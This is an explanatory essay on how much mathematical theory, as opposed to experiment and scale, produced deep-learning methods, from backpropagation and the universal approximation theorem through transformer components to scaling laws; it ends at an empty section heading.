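# How much mathematical theory has contributed to progress in deep learning

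## What is deep learning, and what would it mean for theory to drive it?

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs by adjusting numbers instead of writing rules. An engineer sets up a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, feeds it examples, and runs an automatic procedure that changes the numbers until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Image recognition, machine translation and chatbots all use it. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved many theorems about deep learning over several decades, but people disagree about how much those theorems helped anyone build better systems. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about theory in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, but they concede that practitioners still train networks with methods that came largely from trial and error, and that theory plays little role in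 daily practice.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and θ (theta) is all the adjustable numbers, known as parameters or weights. The function consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds the results and one more adjustable number, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function called the activation function. A popular one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and a deep network has several of them.

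A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 parameters. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) wrote that a typical system at the time might have hundreds of millions. The largest language models now have hundreds of billions or more.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The procedure moves every parameter a little way against its slope:

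new θ = old θ − η × gradient

The number η (eta) is the learning rate. Suppose a model has a single parameter w and the loss L(w) = (w − 3)², which is smallest at w = 3. The slope of the loss is 2(w − 3). At w = 0, the loss is 9 and the slope is −6, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes w to 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6, and the loss drops to 5.76. The next step changes w to 1.08, and later steps bring it closer to 3. Real training updates all parameters at once in the same way, usually estimating the slopes from a small batch of examples at each step.

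The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone has to choose before training. The number of layers and their width (how many units each has) are also hyperparameters. People usually choose them by training several times with different values and comparing the results, which uses compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training or experiments.

Lowering the loss on the training examples is a means to generalization, which is good performance on data not used in training. People measure it on a separate set of test data. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, gave an early demonstration. They wrote out two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, as 104 facts of the form (person, relationship, person). They trained a network on 100 of the facts, and it then got the remaining four right.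 Four test cases is not many, but researchers still test generalization by holding data back.

It isn't obvious that networks should generalize well, because most modern ones are overparameterized, meaning they have more adjustable numbers than training examples. Suppose the model is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the only training example has the input (1, 1) and the output 3. The weights (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) all fit it perfectly, but for the new input (1, 0) they predict 3, 0 and 1.5, and the training example gives no reason to prefer one of these predictions. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) notes that statistical learning theory predicted such models would do poorly on new data. Large networks often do well anyway, and it has been hard to explain why using generalization bounds, which are theorems that limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its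 training data.

### What mathematics can contribute

None of this works without mathematics. One could get the slopes by nudging one weight, running the whole network again to see how the loss changed, and repeating this for every other weight, but a network with a hundred million weights would then need a hundred million runs for one step. Backpropagation, the procedure that Rumelhart and colleagues described, works backwards from the output, computing each layer's slopes from those of the layer after it, and gets all of them with only as much computation as a few runs. LeCun and colleagues call it "nothing more than a practical application of the chain rule", the calculus rule for differentiating a function of a function. Since deep learning clearly uses mathematics, the useful question is how often theorems and derivations were the source of its methods.

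"Theory" can mean quite different things here, and the one-parameter example is enough to show them.

A little algebra proves that each step of gradient descent on (w − 3)², with learning rate η, multiplies w − 3 by exactly 1 − 2η. The procedure therefore converges to the minimum from any starting point if η is between 0 and 1, and gets further away if η is above 1. Because this is a theorem, nobody needs to run the procedure to know it.

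The same formula also gives a way to choose the step size. With η at 0.5, the multiplier is zero, so gradient descent reaches 3 in one step. Someone who had been using 0.1 now has a better value, and a more general rule of matching the step size to how sharply the loss curves. A method derived this way can be useful well outside the original case, since anyone can test it elsewhere. Simon and colleagues' example from real networks is μP, a set of rules for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width, so that settings tuned on a small model suit a large one.

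Someone who knows no calculus could write down the losses 9, 5.76, 3.69 and 2.36, notice that each is 0.64 times the one before, and correctly predict that the next will be about 1.51. This rule is a fitted empirical law. It predicts the losses well but doesn't explain why they follow the pattern, and it fails when the learning rate changes. Scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data and compute, began as laws of this kind.

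The theorem assumes that the loss is a parabola, which is not true of neural networks. More generally, most of the basic questions about why deep learning works have reassuring answers under certain assumptions, according to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), but those assumptions often fail in practice. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, contrasts a "mathematical style" of theory, which aims at proofs and guarantees, with a "physics style", which aims to describe average behaviour. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, marks which statements are theorems, which are proof sketches and which are empirical laws.

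How much credit theory deserves depends a good deal on what counts as theory. Simon and colleagues list empirical scaling laws among the ways in which theory already helps practice. Someone who counts only proofs and derivations would exclude scaling laws, which are probably the most influential item on the list.

### When theory deserves credit for a method

Research papers often present the mathematics before the experiments, regardless of which was done first, so a derivation at the front of a paper is weak evidence that the method came from it. Better evidence would be that the theory existed before the method, that someone built something different because of it, and that trial and error would not soon have found the same method.

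The last of these is the hardest to answer, because it concerns what would have happened otherwise, but there are clues. If several groups found a method independently, no single group was essential. If the method is a single number that anyone sweeping through settings would have tried, deriving it saved some time at most.

Backpropagation does well by this standard, because the method is itself a mathematical derivation and it changed what people could train. Tinkering might have produced some other workable way to adjust weights, but tuning would not have led people to a way of getting exact slopes for millions of weights with only a few runs' worth of computation. Backpropagation was certainly within many people's reach, but the people who found it did so by derivation. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Berner, Grohs and colleagues, 2021) cites versions of efficient gradient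 computation from 1960, 1962, 1970 and 1986, and Rumelhart and colleagues mention that David Parker and Yann LeCun had found variants independently.

Rumelhart and colleagues used calculus to derive their method, but they had no guarantee that it would find the best solution. They acknowledged that gradient descent might stop in a local minimum, a point where no small change helps although better solutions exist elsewhere. They used it anyway because, in their experiments with many tasks, this very rarely did much harm.

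This standard is deliberately narrow. A theory that explains an existing method may be well worth having, but it doesn't count as having produced the method. Simon and colleagues point to the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics and helped to motivate it.

### The universal approximation theorem

The best-known theorem about neural networks fares much worse. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied networks with a single hidden layer of N units:

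G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_Nσ(y_N·x + θ_N)

The input x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The α's, y's and θ's are the network's parameters, and σ is any continuous function that tends to 0 as its input goes to −∞ and to 1 as its input goes to +∞. Cybenko proved that for every continuous function f and every tolerance ε > 0, some network of this form satisfies |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every input x. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved much the same result by a different method in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (1989). Later work extended the result to essentially any activation function that is not a polynomial, including ReLU.

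With one input, it is easy to see why this should be true. If the weights are large, σ is nearly a step from 0 to 1. Subtracting a second step slightly further to the right leaves a bump. Enough narrow bumps of the right heights, placed side by side, can closely approximate any continuous curve.

If ten bumps are enough for one input, a grid of them needs 100 for two inputs and 10ᵈ for d inputs. Even a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so it would need 10⁷⁸⁴ bumps. Cybenko's theorem puts no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. He acknowledges at the end of the paper that "we have focused only on existence" and that most problems would probably need "astronomical numbers of terms".

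Later theorists said more about how large a network must be. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026), a review, credits Andrew Barron with quantitative error bounds for functions whose Fourier transform meets a certain condition. For these functions, the squared error of a suitable network with N units falls at least as fast as 1/N, whatever the number of inputs. For methods that combine N fixed building blocks, the error in the worst case falls no faster than (1/N) to the power 2/d, where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, halving the error takes about twice as many units in a network, but 2⁵⁰ times as many terms, roughly a million billion, with fixed building blocks. This is a real argument for networks, but the bound also contains a constant that depends on the target function, which nobody knows in advance. It too shows only that suitable weights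 exist, not that training will find them.

The theorem also starts from a known function f, but in practice we have only examples of it. Hornik and colleagues also proved that a network with n hidden units can match any n distinct examples exactly, even if their outputs are random numbers. Since a network can fit anything in this way, its ability to fit real data cannot explain why it goes on to make good predictions.

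Cybenko's proof gives no method for finding a network's weights. It assumes that there is a continuous function that no such network can approximate, and derives a contradiction. Even when a good network exists, training may not find it. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that, for some problems, training can produce a network that is accurate but unstable, meaning that tiny changes to the input can make its output wrong, even though a network that is both accurate and stable exists.

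Hornik and colleagues concluded that any failure in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target. These three causes cover most of what can go wrong for an engineer.

The universal approximation theorem came three years after the backpropagation paper, and Hornik and colleagues said they were responding to successes people had already had, which they wanted to show were or weren't flukes. It is also hard to find much that anyone built differently because of the theorem. As design advice, it would suggest that one hidden layer is enough, but by 2015 LeCun and colleagues were describing networks of 5 to 20 layers. The theorem and its extensions cover both ReLU and the older S-shaped functions, so they give no reason to choose between them. ReLU became popular because networks with many layers typically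 learn much faster with it. Universality isn't special to neural networks, since polynomials and Fourier series have it too, and Cybenko describes the result as a generalization of Fourier series.

Some theorems favour depth. Guido Montúfar and colleagues showed in 2014 that the maximum number of flat pieces in a ReLU network's output can grow exponentially with the number of layers. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* treats this as a rigorous explanation for the use of deep models. It may be part of the explanation, but deep networks were already recognizing speech on Android phones by the time the result appeared.

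At most, the universal approximation theorem influenced practice by reassuring researchers. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown how little the simplest networks, those without trainable hidden layers, could represent, and larger networks might have had a similar limit. The theorem settled that question. It is unclear how many people this kept in the field, but LeCun and colleagues recall that machine-learning researchers largely abandoned neural networks in the late 1990s, about a decade after the proof. A common belief at the time was that gradient descent would get stuck in poor local minima, which is a problem with training that the theorem does not address. LeCun and colleagues report that, in practice, large networks nearly always reach solutions of similar quality, regardless of where training starts.

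## Where did the parts of a modern model come from?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through dozens of layers, most of which contain two blocks. The attention block lets each token's vector take in information from other tokens. The feed-forward block, a small network with one hidden layer, processes each vector separately. This design is called the transformer. Its builders combined parts that different people had introduced for different reasons, hardly any of which were theorems, though most were better than guesses.

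### Activation functions

The sigmoid, an older S-shaped activation function defined as σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), has a slope of at most 0.25. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive layers so, ignoring the weights, ten sigmoid layers shrink a gradient to less than a millionth of its original size. ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive input. In 2011 Xavier Glorot and colleagues also argued for ReLU from neuroscience, since real neurons are silent most of the time. ReLU's training speed probably persuaded more people. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton reported that a ReLU network reached a given training error about six times faster than the same network with an S-shaped function.

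Most current language models use a gated activation instead. An ordinary feed-forward block computes ReLU(xW)W₂, where x is the token's vector and W and W₂ are tables of weights. A gated block multiplies x by two separate tables, applies an activation function to one of the results, and multiplies the two results together, number by number. The most popular version is SwiGLU:

(Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂, where Swish(z) = z·σ(z)

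If a number in xV is 3 and the matching number in xW is 2, the product is about 5.3. If the matching number is −5, the product is only about −0.1, so the gate is nearly closed. Yann Dauphin and colleagues introduced gated units of this kind in 2016, using a sigmoid as the gate, and argued that gradients pass more easily through the path without the sigmoid. Researchers found Swish in 2017 through an automated search of candidate functions.

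In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) trained eight versions of one model to fill in missing stretches of text. Gated blocks have three weight matrices instead of two, so he cut their hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to match the ungated versions in parameters and compute.

| Feed-forward block | Gated? | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | no | 1.677 |
| GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) | no | 1.679 |
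| Swish | no | 1.683 |
| GLU (sigmoid gate) | yes | 1.663 |
| Bilinear (no activation function) | yes | 1.648 |
| ReGLU (ReLU gate) | yes | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU (Swish gate) | yes | 1.636 |
| GEGLU (GELU gate) | yes | 1.633 |

Every gated block beat every ordinary one. Multiplying two results with no activation function beat the original sigmoid gate, which suggests that the multiplication matters more than the function. Shazeer ran each full-length training only once, but in shorter repeated runs the standard deviation was 0.01 or less. The gap between ReLU and the best gated blocks is therefore unlikely to be noise, though the gap between GEGLU and SwiGLU could easily be. He did not explain why the gated blocks did better, writing "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

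Gated blocks again performed better in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), where GEGLU had a loss of 1.807, against 1.865 for the standard transformer. The same comparison included SELU, an activation function that did come with a theorem. Günter Klambauer and colleagues had proved in 2017 that, under certain conditions, SELU keeps the mean and variance of each layer's outputs close to 0 and 1. Its loss was 1.967, worse than plain ReLU's. This wasn't a fair test of the theorem, because transformers already have other parts that control the mean and variance, but the proof didn't help predict which function would work best in a transformer.

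### Dropout

Dropout sets a random fraction of the units' outputs to zero at each training step, so that no unit can depend too heavily on particular others. Nitish Srivastava and colleagues set out the method in 2014 and compared it to sexual reproduction, which keeps breaking up sets of genes. They presented the comparison as motivation and relied on experiments for evidence. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani later reinterpreted dropout as a form of approximate Bayesian inference.

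Dropout helped the first transformer. When Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed it in *Attention Is All You Need*, their English-to-German score fell from 25.8 to 24.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. But dropout largely disappeared from pre-training, the long first phase of training on general text, because datasets grew. Dropout reduces overfitting, which means fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones, and overfitting matters less when there is a huge amount of text to train on. Shazeer got better results by leaving dropout out of pre-training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, also set it to zero for web-scale data and described this as common practice for transformers.

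### Batch normalization

*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced a method that let image networks train many times faster. For each unit, the method takes the totals for the examples in the current batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Totals of 2, 4, 6 and 8 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies each result by a learned parameter γ and adds another, β, so it can recover the original scale if that lowers the loss.

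They reasoned that each layer has to keep adjusting during training because its inputs come from the layers below, which are also changing. They called this change in the distribution of inputs internal covariate shift and argued that holding the mean and variance steady would reduce it. In a small network for recognizing digits, they plotted the inputs to a typical unit during training, and these moved much less with batch normalization.

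The evidence that batch normalization sped up training was very strong. The baseline network needed 31 million steps to reach 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Adding batch normalization alone cut this to 13.3 million steps. With several further changes, including a learning rate five times higher, it took 2.1 million. The baseline network failed to train at all at that learning rate.

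The explanation that batch normalization works by reducing internal covariate shift spread along with the method, although Ioffe and Szegedy had given no numerical measure of the shift. *Normalization Propagation* (2016), for example, credited them with identifying an important problem and proposed another way to remove it.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by deliberately causing the shift. They trained three versions of an image network: one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with random noise added after it. The noise had a different mean and spread at every step, so it brought back the instability that batch normalization was meant to remove. The noisy network trained almost as well as the one with batch normalization alone, and much better than the one without it, even though its layers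 had the least stable inputs of the three. The same amount of noise stopped the network without batch normalization from training at all.

The mean and variance might be the wrong things to measure, so Santurkar and colleagues also tried a definition closer to the idea that a layer's task keeps changing. They computed a layer's gradient, updated all the layers below it, and computed the gradient again. If batch normalization reduced the shift, it should have made the two gradients more alike, but it often made them less alike. In a 25-layer network with no activation functions, the two gradients were nearly identical without batch normalization and almost uncorrelated when it was added, yet the normalized network still trained far better.

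Santurkar and colleagues argued instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. A gradient gives the slope at the current point, so a large step is only safe if the slope stays similar along the way. Moving along the gradient direction at various moments in training, they found that gradients changed much less with batch normalization, early on by a factor of nearly 100. They also proved a supporting theorem. Let g be the list of slopes of the loss with respect to one unit's m totals in a batch, and g′ the same list after inserting batch normalization. Then

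|g′|² ≤ (γ²/σ²) × (|g|² − (1·g)²/m − (ŷ·g)²/m)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the totals, ŷ is the list of normalized totals, and 1·g is the sum of the slopes. Adding the same amount to every total, or stretching them all about their mean, doesn't change the normalized values. The loss is therefore flat in those two directions, which is where the two subtracted terms come from.

The theorem covers one inserted layer at one moment in training, with γ and β fixed, and it guarantees smaller slopes only if γ is no larger than σ. Smoothness may plausibly speed up training, but the theorem is much weaker evidence for this explanation than the noise experiment is against the old one. Santurkar and colleagues also found that dividing by other measures of size worked about as well as dividing by the standard deviation, even when this made the inputs' distribution shift more. They suggested that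 batch normalization's success might be "somewhat serendipitous".

Ioffe and Szegedy made two calculations that hold whether or not internal covariate shift matters. In the first, normalization happens outside the gradient step. If a step raises a unit's added constant b, subtracting the mean cancels the change, so the loss stays the same and b can grow forever. Their early models had blown up in a similar way, so they built normalization into the network, where backpropagation takes it into account. They also showed that doubling a layer's weights leaves its normalized output unchanged and halves the gradient for those weights, which helps to explain why high learning rates became safe.

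Language models use variants of batch normalization. Layer normalization, from 2016, computes the mean and variance across the units for a single example, so the result doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. RMSNorm, now the usual choice, is simpler and divides each vector by its root mean square. Neither method keeps the distribution of any one unit steady across examples, which is another reason to doubt that batch normalization helps by doing so.

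### Residual connections

A 56-layer network should be able to match the training error of a 20-layer one, because it could copy those 20 layers and have the other 36 pass their inputs through unchanged. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015) nevertheless reported higher training error for a 56-layer network than for a 20-layer one. Gradient descent hadn't found a good solution even though one existed. The universal approximation theorem likewise guarantees that a good solution exists but not that training will find it.

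Adding layers to a plain network can make it less accurate. On ImageNet, going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error from 27.94% to 28.54%. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" addressed this by making it easy for layers to pass their input through unchanged. A residual block computes y = x + F(x), where F is a couple of ordinary layers, so if their weights are zero, the output equals the input. With these shortcuts, which add no parameters, going from 18 to 34 layers lowered the error from 27.88% to 25.03%.

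Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the reason their deep networks without residual connections were hard to train, although people often say that residual connections work by stopping gradients from vanishing. Those networks already had batch normalization, and the researchers had checked that the gradients were a healthy size. They left the cause for future work.

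The derivation came about three months later. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, showed that if nothing alters the signal on the shortcuts, then block L receives x_L = x_l + (the sum of all the F's in between). Differentiating gives

gradient at block l = gradient at block L × (1 + a term from the F's)

A residual block adds its input to the output of its branch, so its derivative includes a 1, which lets part of the gradient pass undiminished through any number of blocks. If each shortcut multiplied its signal by 0.9 instead, only about 0.5% would survive 50 blocks. The original design applied ReLU after each addition, in the middle of this path. Kaiming He and colleagues moved it into the branch, and ablations (experiments that remove or revert one component) supported the change. The analysis therefore improved the method, though it played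 no part in inventing it. Another group developed "highway networks", which have gated shortcuts, at about the same time, so the field would probably have had something similar anyway.

### Attention and the transformer

Around 2014, a neural translation system read a sentence word by word with a recurrent network, which updates one vector as it goes, and a second network wrote the translation from the final vector. Quality dropped sharply for long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, conjectured that squeezing a whole sentence into one vector of fixed length was the bottleneck. They kept a vector h_j for every source word and gave the second network a fresh weighted average for each word i that it wrote:

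c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j, with α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

A small network learns to compute the score e_ij, which measures how relevant source word j is to output word i. After training on sentences of up to 50 words, the system scored 26.75 BLEU, compared with 17.82 without attention, and its performance did not drop on sentences of 50 words or more. The conjecture was an informal argument about capacity, and the experiment supported it.

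Vaswani and colleagues, then mostly at Google, kept the attention and threw out the recurrence. Their main motive was engineering. A recurrent network can't compute its state at word 100 until it has finished word 99, while the chips used for training are fast only when they do many calculations at once. Attention handles all positions together, as a few large matrix multiplications. Each token produces a query, a key and a value, and the layer computes

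softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V

where Q, K and V stack up all the queries, keys and values, d_k is the length of a key, and softmax is the same exponential weighting as in the α formula. They chose to score tokens with dot products, instead of with a small network as before, because fast matrix-multiplication code already existed. Their large model scored 28.4 BLEU on English to German, more than 2 points above the previous best, after three and a half days on eight chips.

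"Attention Is All You Need" gave some theoretical arguments for its design. In a recurrent network, a signal between two words n positions apart has to pass through about n steps, but attention connects them in one, and earlier work on gradient flow had suggested that shorter paths make long-range connections easier to learn. The paper also justified dividing attention scores by √d_k, where d_k is the dimension of the query and key vectors. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. With d_k = 64, the scores have a standard deviation of 8, and a token that scores 8 higher than another gets about 3,000 times its weight, which leaves almost no gradient. Dividing by √64 reduces that ratio to 2.7. Trying out a few scaling factors would have led to a similar choice.

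Much of the rest of the transformer's design came from trial and error. A footnote in "Attention Is All You Need" credits Niki Parmar with evaluating "countless model variants". The model runs several attention operations, or heads, side by side in each layer. In the paper's tests, a model with eight heads scored 25.8 BLEU, compared with 24.9 for one head and 25.4 for 32. By 2020, theorists had proved that transformers are universal approximators for functions of sequences, but the design already dominated language modelling by then.

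### Position encodings

Shuffling the tokens that go into a plain attention layer shuffles its outputs in the same way, so the layer cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Vaswani and colleagues therefore added sine and cosine waves of many different wavelengths to the token vectors. They reasoned that this would make relative positions easy to learn, because shifting by k places is a linear operation on the waves. Learned position vectors gave nearly identical results, 25.7 BLEU against 25.8 for the waves.

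Rotary position encoding, which Jianlin Su and colleagues proposed in 2021, is a much better example of derivation. They began with the requirement that the score between two tokens should depend on their positions only through the distance between them, and looked for a function that satisfied it. Their method groups the numbers in a query and a key into pairs and treats each pair as a point in the plane. It rotates the query at position m by an angle mθ and the key at position n by nθ, which changes the angle between them from a to a + (m − n)θ. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so their dot product depends only on m − n and on what the tokens contain. However, Gundlach and colleagues measured only a small gain in efficiency from position encodings.

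### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward block with many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Robert Jacobs and colleagues described a version in 1991, and Shazeer and colleagues applied the idea to large language networks in 2017. The purpose is mostly to save compute. Extra parameters let a model store more, but every parameter used on a token requires compute, so it is more efficient to have many and use few at a time.

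*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* included one such model, the Switch Transformer. It had 1.1 billion parameters, compared with 223 million in the standard transformer, but used almost the same number of operations and reached a lower loss (1.775 versus 1.865). Routing is difficult because routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. Designers have addressed this with balancing rules and small penalties, which they chose mostly by experiment.

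### Intuition, experiment and the models of 2026

Zachary Lipton, in KDnuggets' *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism*, argued in 2015 that large datasets and parallel computing had made it possible to test many ideas quickly without guarantees, and that "empirical studies backed by strong intuition" were winning. The intuition matters because experiments can only compare candidates that someone has thought of. Nobody would stumble on rotary encoding by changing settings at random, and residual connections came from a precise argument about what a deeper network ought to be able to do. Ideas about gradient flow and symmetry greatly narrowed the search, even though they were not theorems about trained networks. They were much less useful for choosing between closely matched candidates, and batch normalization shows that a wrong idea can also lead to a good method.

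Most of these parts are still in use, at least where developers disclose their designs. The leading American labs disclose little, so the evidence comes mainly from open models. Raschka finds in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that recent models are structurally similar to GPT-2 from 2019, with rotary encodings and SwiGLU in place of older parts. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) keeps the transformer and mixture of experts. Its larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token. A community reproduction, *Open DeepSeek-V4*, lists RMSNorm, rotary encodings and a version of SwiGLU among its components.

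Attention has changed the most. Comparing every token with every other takes about n²d operations for n tokens and vectors of length d, while a recurrent layer takes about nd². Attention therefore takes fewer operations for a single sentence, but about 140 times as many for a million tokens and vectors of length 7,168. DeepSeek-V4 compresses the stored keys and values, while Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, replaces most of its attention layers with recurrent layers that have a fixed-size memory, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses the same kind of recurrent layer for three in every four layers. The developers say they chose it because it lowered the loss by about 0.02 compared with a closely related layer, in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters,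 and because it gave better test scores.

Residual connections are changing too. In Kimi K3, each layer can select from the outputs of earlier blocks instead of receiving one running sum. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), the model's 93 layers form eight blocks, so a layer selects from at most nine vectors.

DeepSeek-V4 instead carries four parallel copies of the running sum and mixes them at every layer with a learned 4-by-4 matrix. An earlier version of this idea often became unstable in deep networks. A matrix that amplifies its input by 10% would, over 60 layers, amplify it about 300 times. The developers fixed this with a fact from linear algebra. If a matrix has no negative entries and each of its rows and columns adds up to 1, it can never make a vector longer, and neither can any product of such matrices. To get such a matrix, they make all the entries positive and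 then rescale the columns and rows in turn. Repeating this forever would converge to an exact solution, but they stop after 20 rounds and use the approximation.

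## How much of the progress came from scale rather than new ideas?

Most parts of a modern language model were invented several years ago, but training runs have grown far larger. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, or nearly 5,000-fold over six years. Models may therefore have improved mainly because developers made them bigger and trained them on more text.

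### Scaling laws

Scaling laws relate the loss to the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the training compute C. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss followed power laws such as

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. The exponent was 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, as long as nothing else was limiting the model, so halving the loss takes a million times as much compute. The gains are slow but steady, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

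The transformer's size affected its loss much more than its shape did. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 while keeping the number of non-embedding parameters fixed, and the loss changed by only a few percent.

A developer can fit scaling laws to small, cheap runs and predict what a large run will achieve before paying for it. The laws also help a developer divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data, since training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best N grows with compute C as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27. Given ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the model about five times larger but not quite double the data. Developers largely did so. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had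 530 billion, but all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their formulas contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters. At that size, the compute law predicted a lower loss than was possible under the data law with so little training text, so at least one of the laws had to fail by then.

### How more experiments corrected the advice

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted the formula

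loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Calculus then gives the best N and D for a fixed amount of compute C. Replacing D with C/(6N) and setting the derivative to zero gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)), or about C^0.45, and the best D as about C^0.55. Hoffmann and colleagues also analysed their runs in two other ways, which gave exponents within 0.01 of 0.5 for both N and D. Model size and data should thus grow at about the same rate, each roughly tripling when compute goes up tenfold.

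For Gopher, the formula gives a loss of 1.690 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993, so the shortage of data added about five times as much loss as the model's limited size. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives 1.690 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task, though it also used a newer optimizer, so size and data weren't the only differences between the models.

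Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the earlier mistake partly to the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate over the course of training, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model. To estimate the loss of a shorter run, they used the loss partway through this schedule, when the learning rate was still high. This made training on less data look worse than it was. Most of their models were also small, with many under 100 million parameters.

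In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) found more important causes of the discrepancy by repeating the original set-up and correcting one thing at a time. Their starting exponent for model size was close to 0.88, the value Kaplan and colleagues had before adjusting for batch size.

- Counting the compute used by the last layer lowered the exponent to 0.70. A transformer with four layers of width 256 has about 3 million parameters in its blocks but 13 million in the final layer, which scores 50,257 possible tokens. Leaving that layer out badly distorts the cost of small models.
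- Correcting the warm-up lowered it to 0.60. Kaplan and colleagues had raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.57 billion tokens. At the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, a model with 10 million parameters would finish its training before the warm-up ended.
- Tuning the optimizer's settings lowered it to 0.52. The learning rate in these runs didn't decay at all, so the decay schedule was probably not the main problem.

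Small models were enough to find these mistakes. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reproduced the disagreement in two-layer transformers with a context of 100 tokens, by including or excluding the parameters that represent the vocabulary. They also argue that the three-term formula often fits worse than the alternatives and has little theoretical support.

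Even the corrected ratio of training tokens to parameters isn't fixed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) note in *Chinchilla Scaling* that others have confirmed that model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate, but that the best ratio is lower when the text is of higher quality. Developers now also deliberately train well above this ratio, because a smaller model is cheaper to run after training.

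Calculus helped turn the fitted formula into a recommendation, but the error was in the measured exponents. Only further measurement could have caught it, because no theory predicted what the exponents should be.

### Why the exponents are hard to explain

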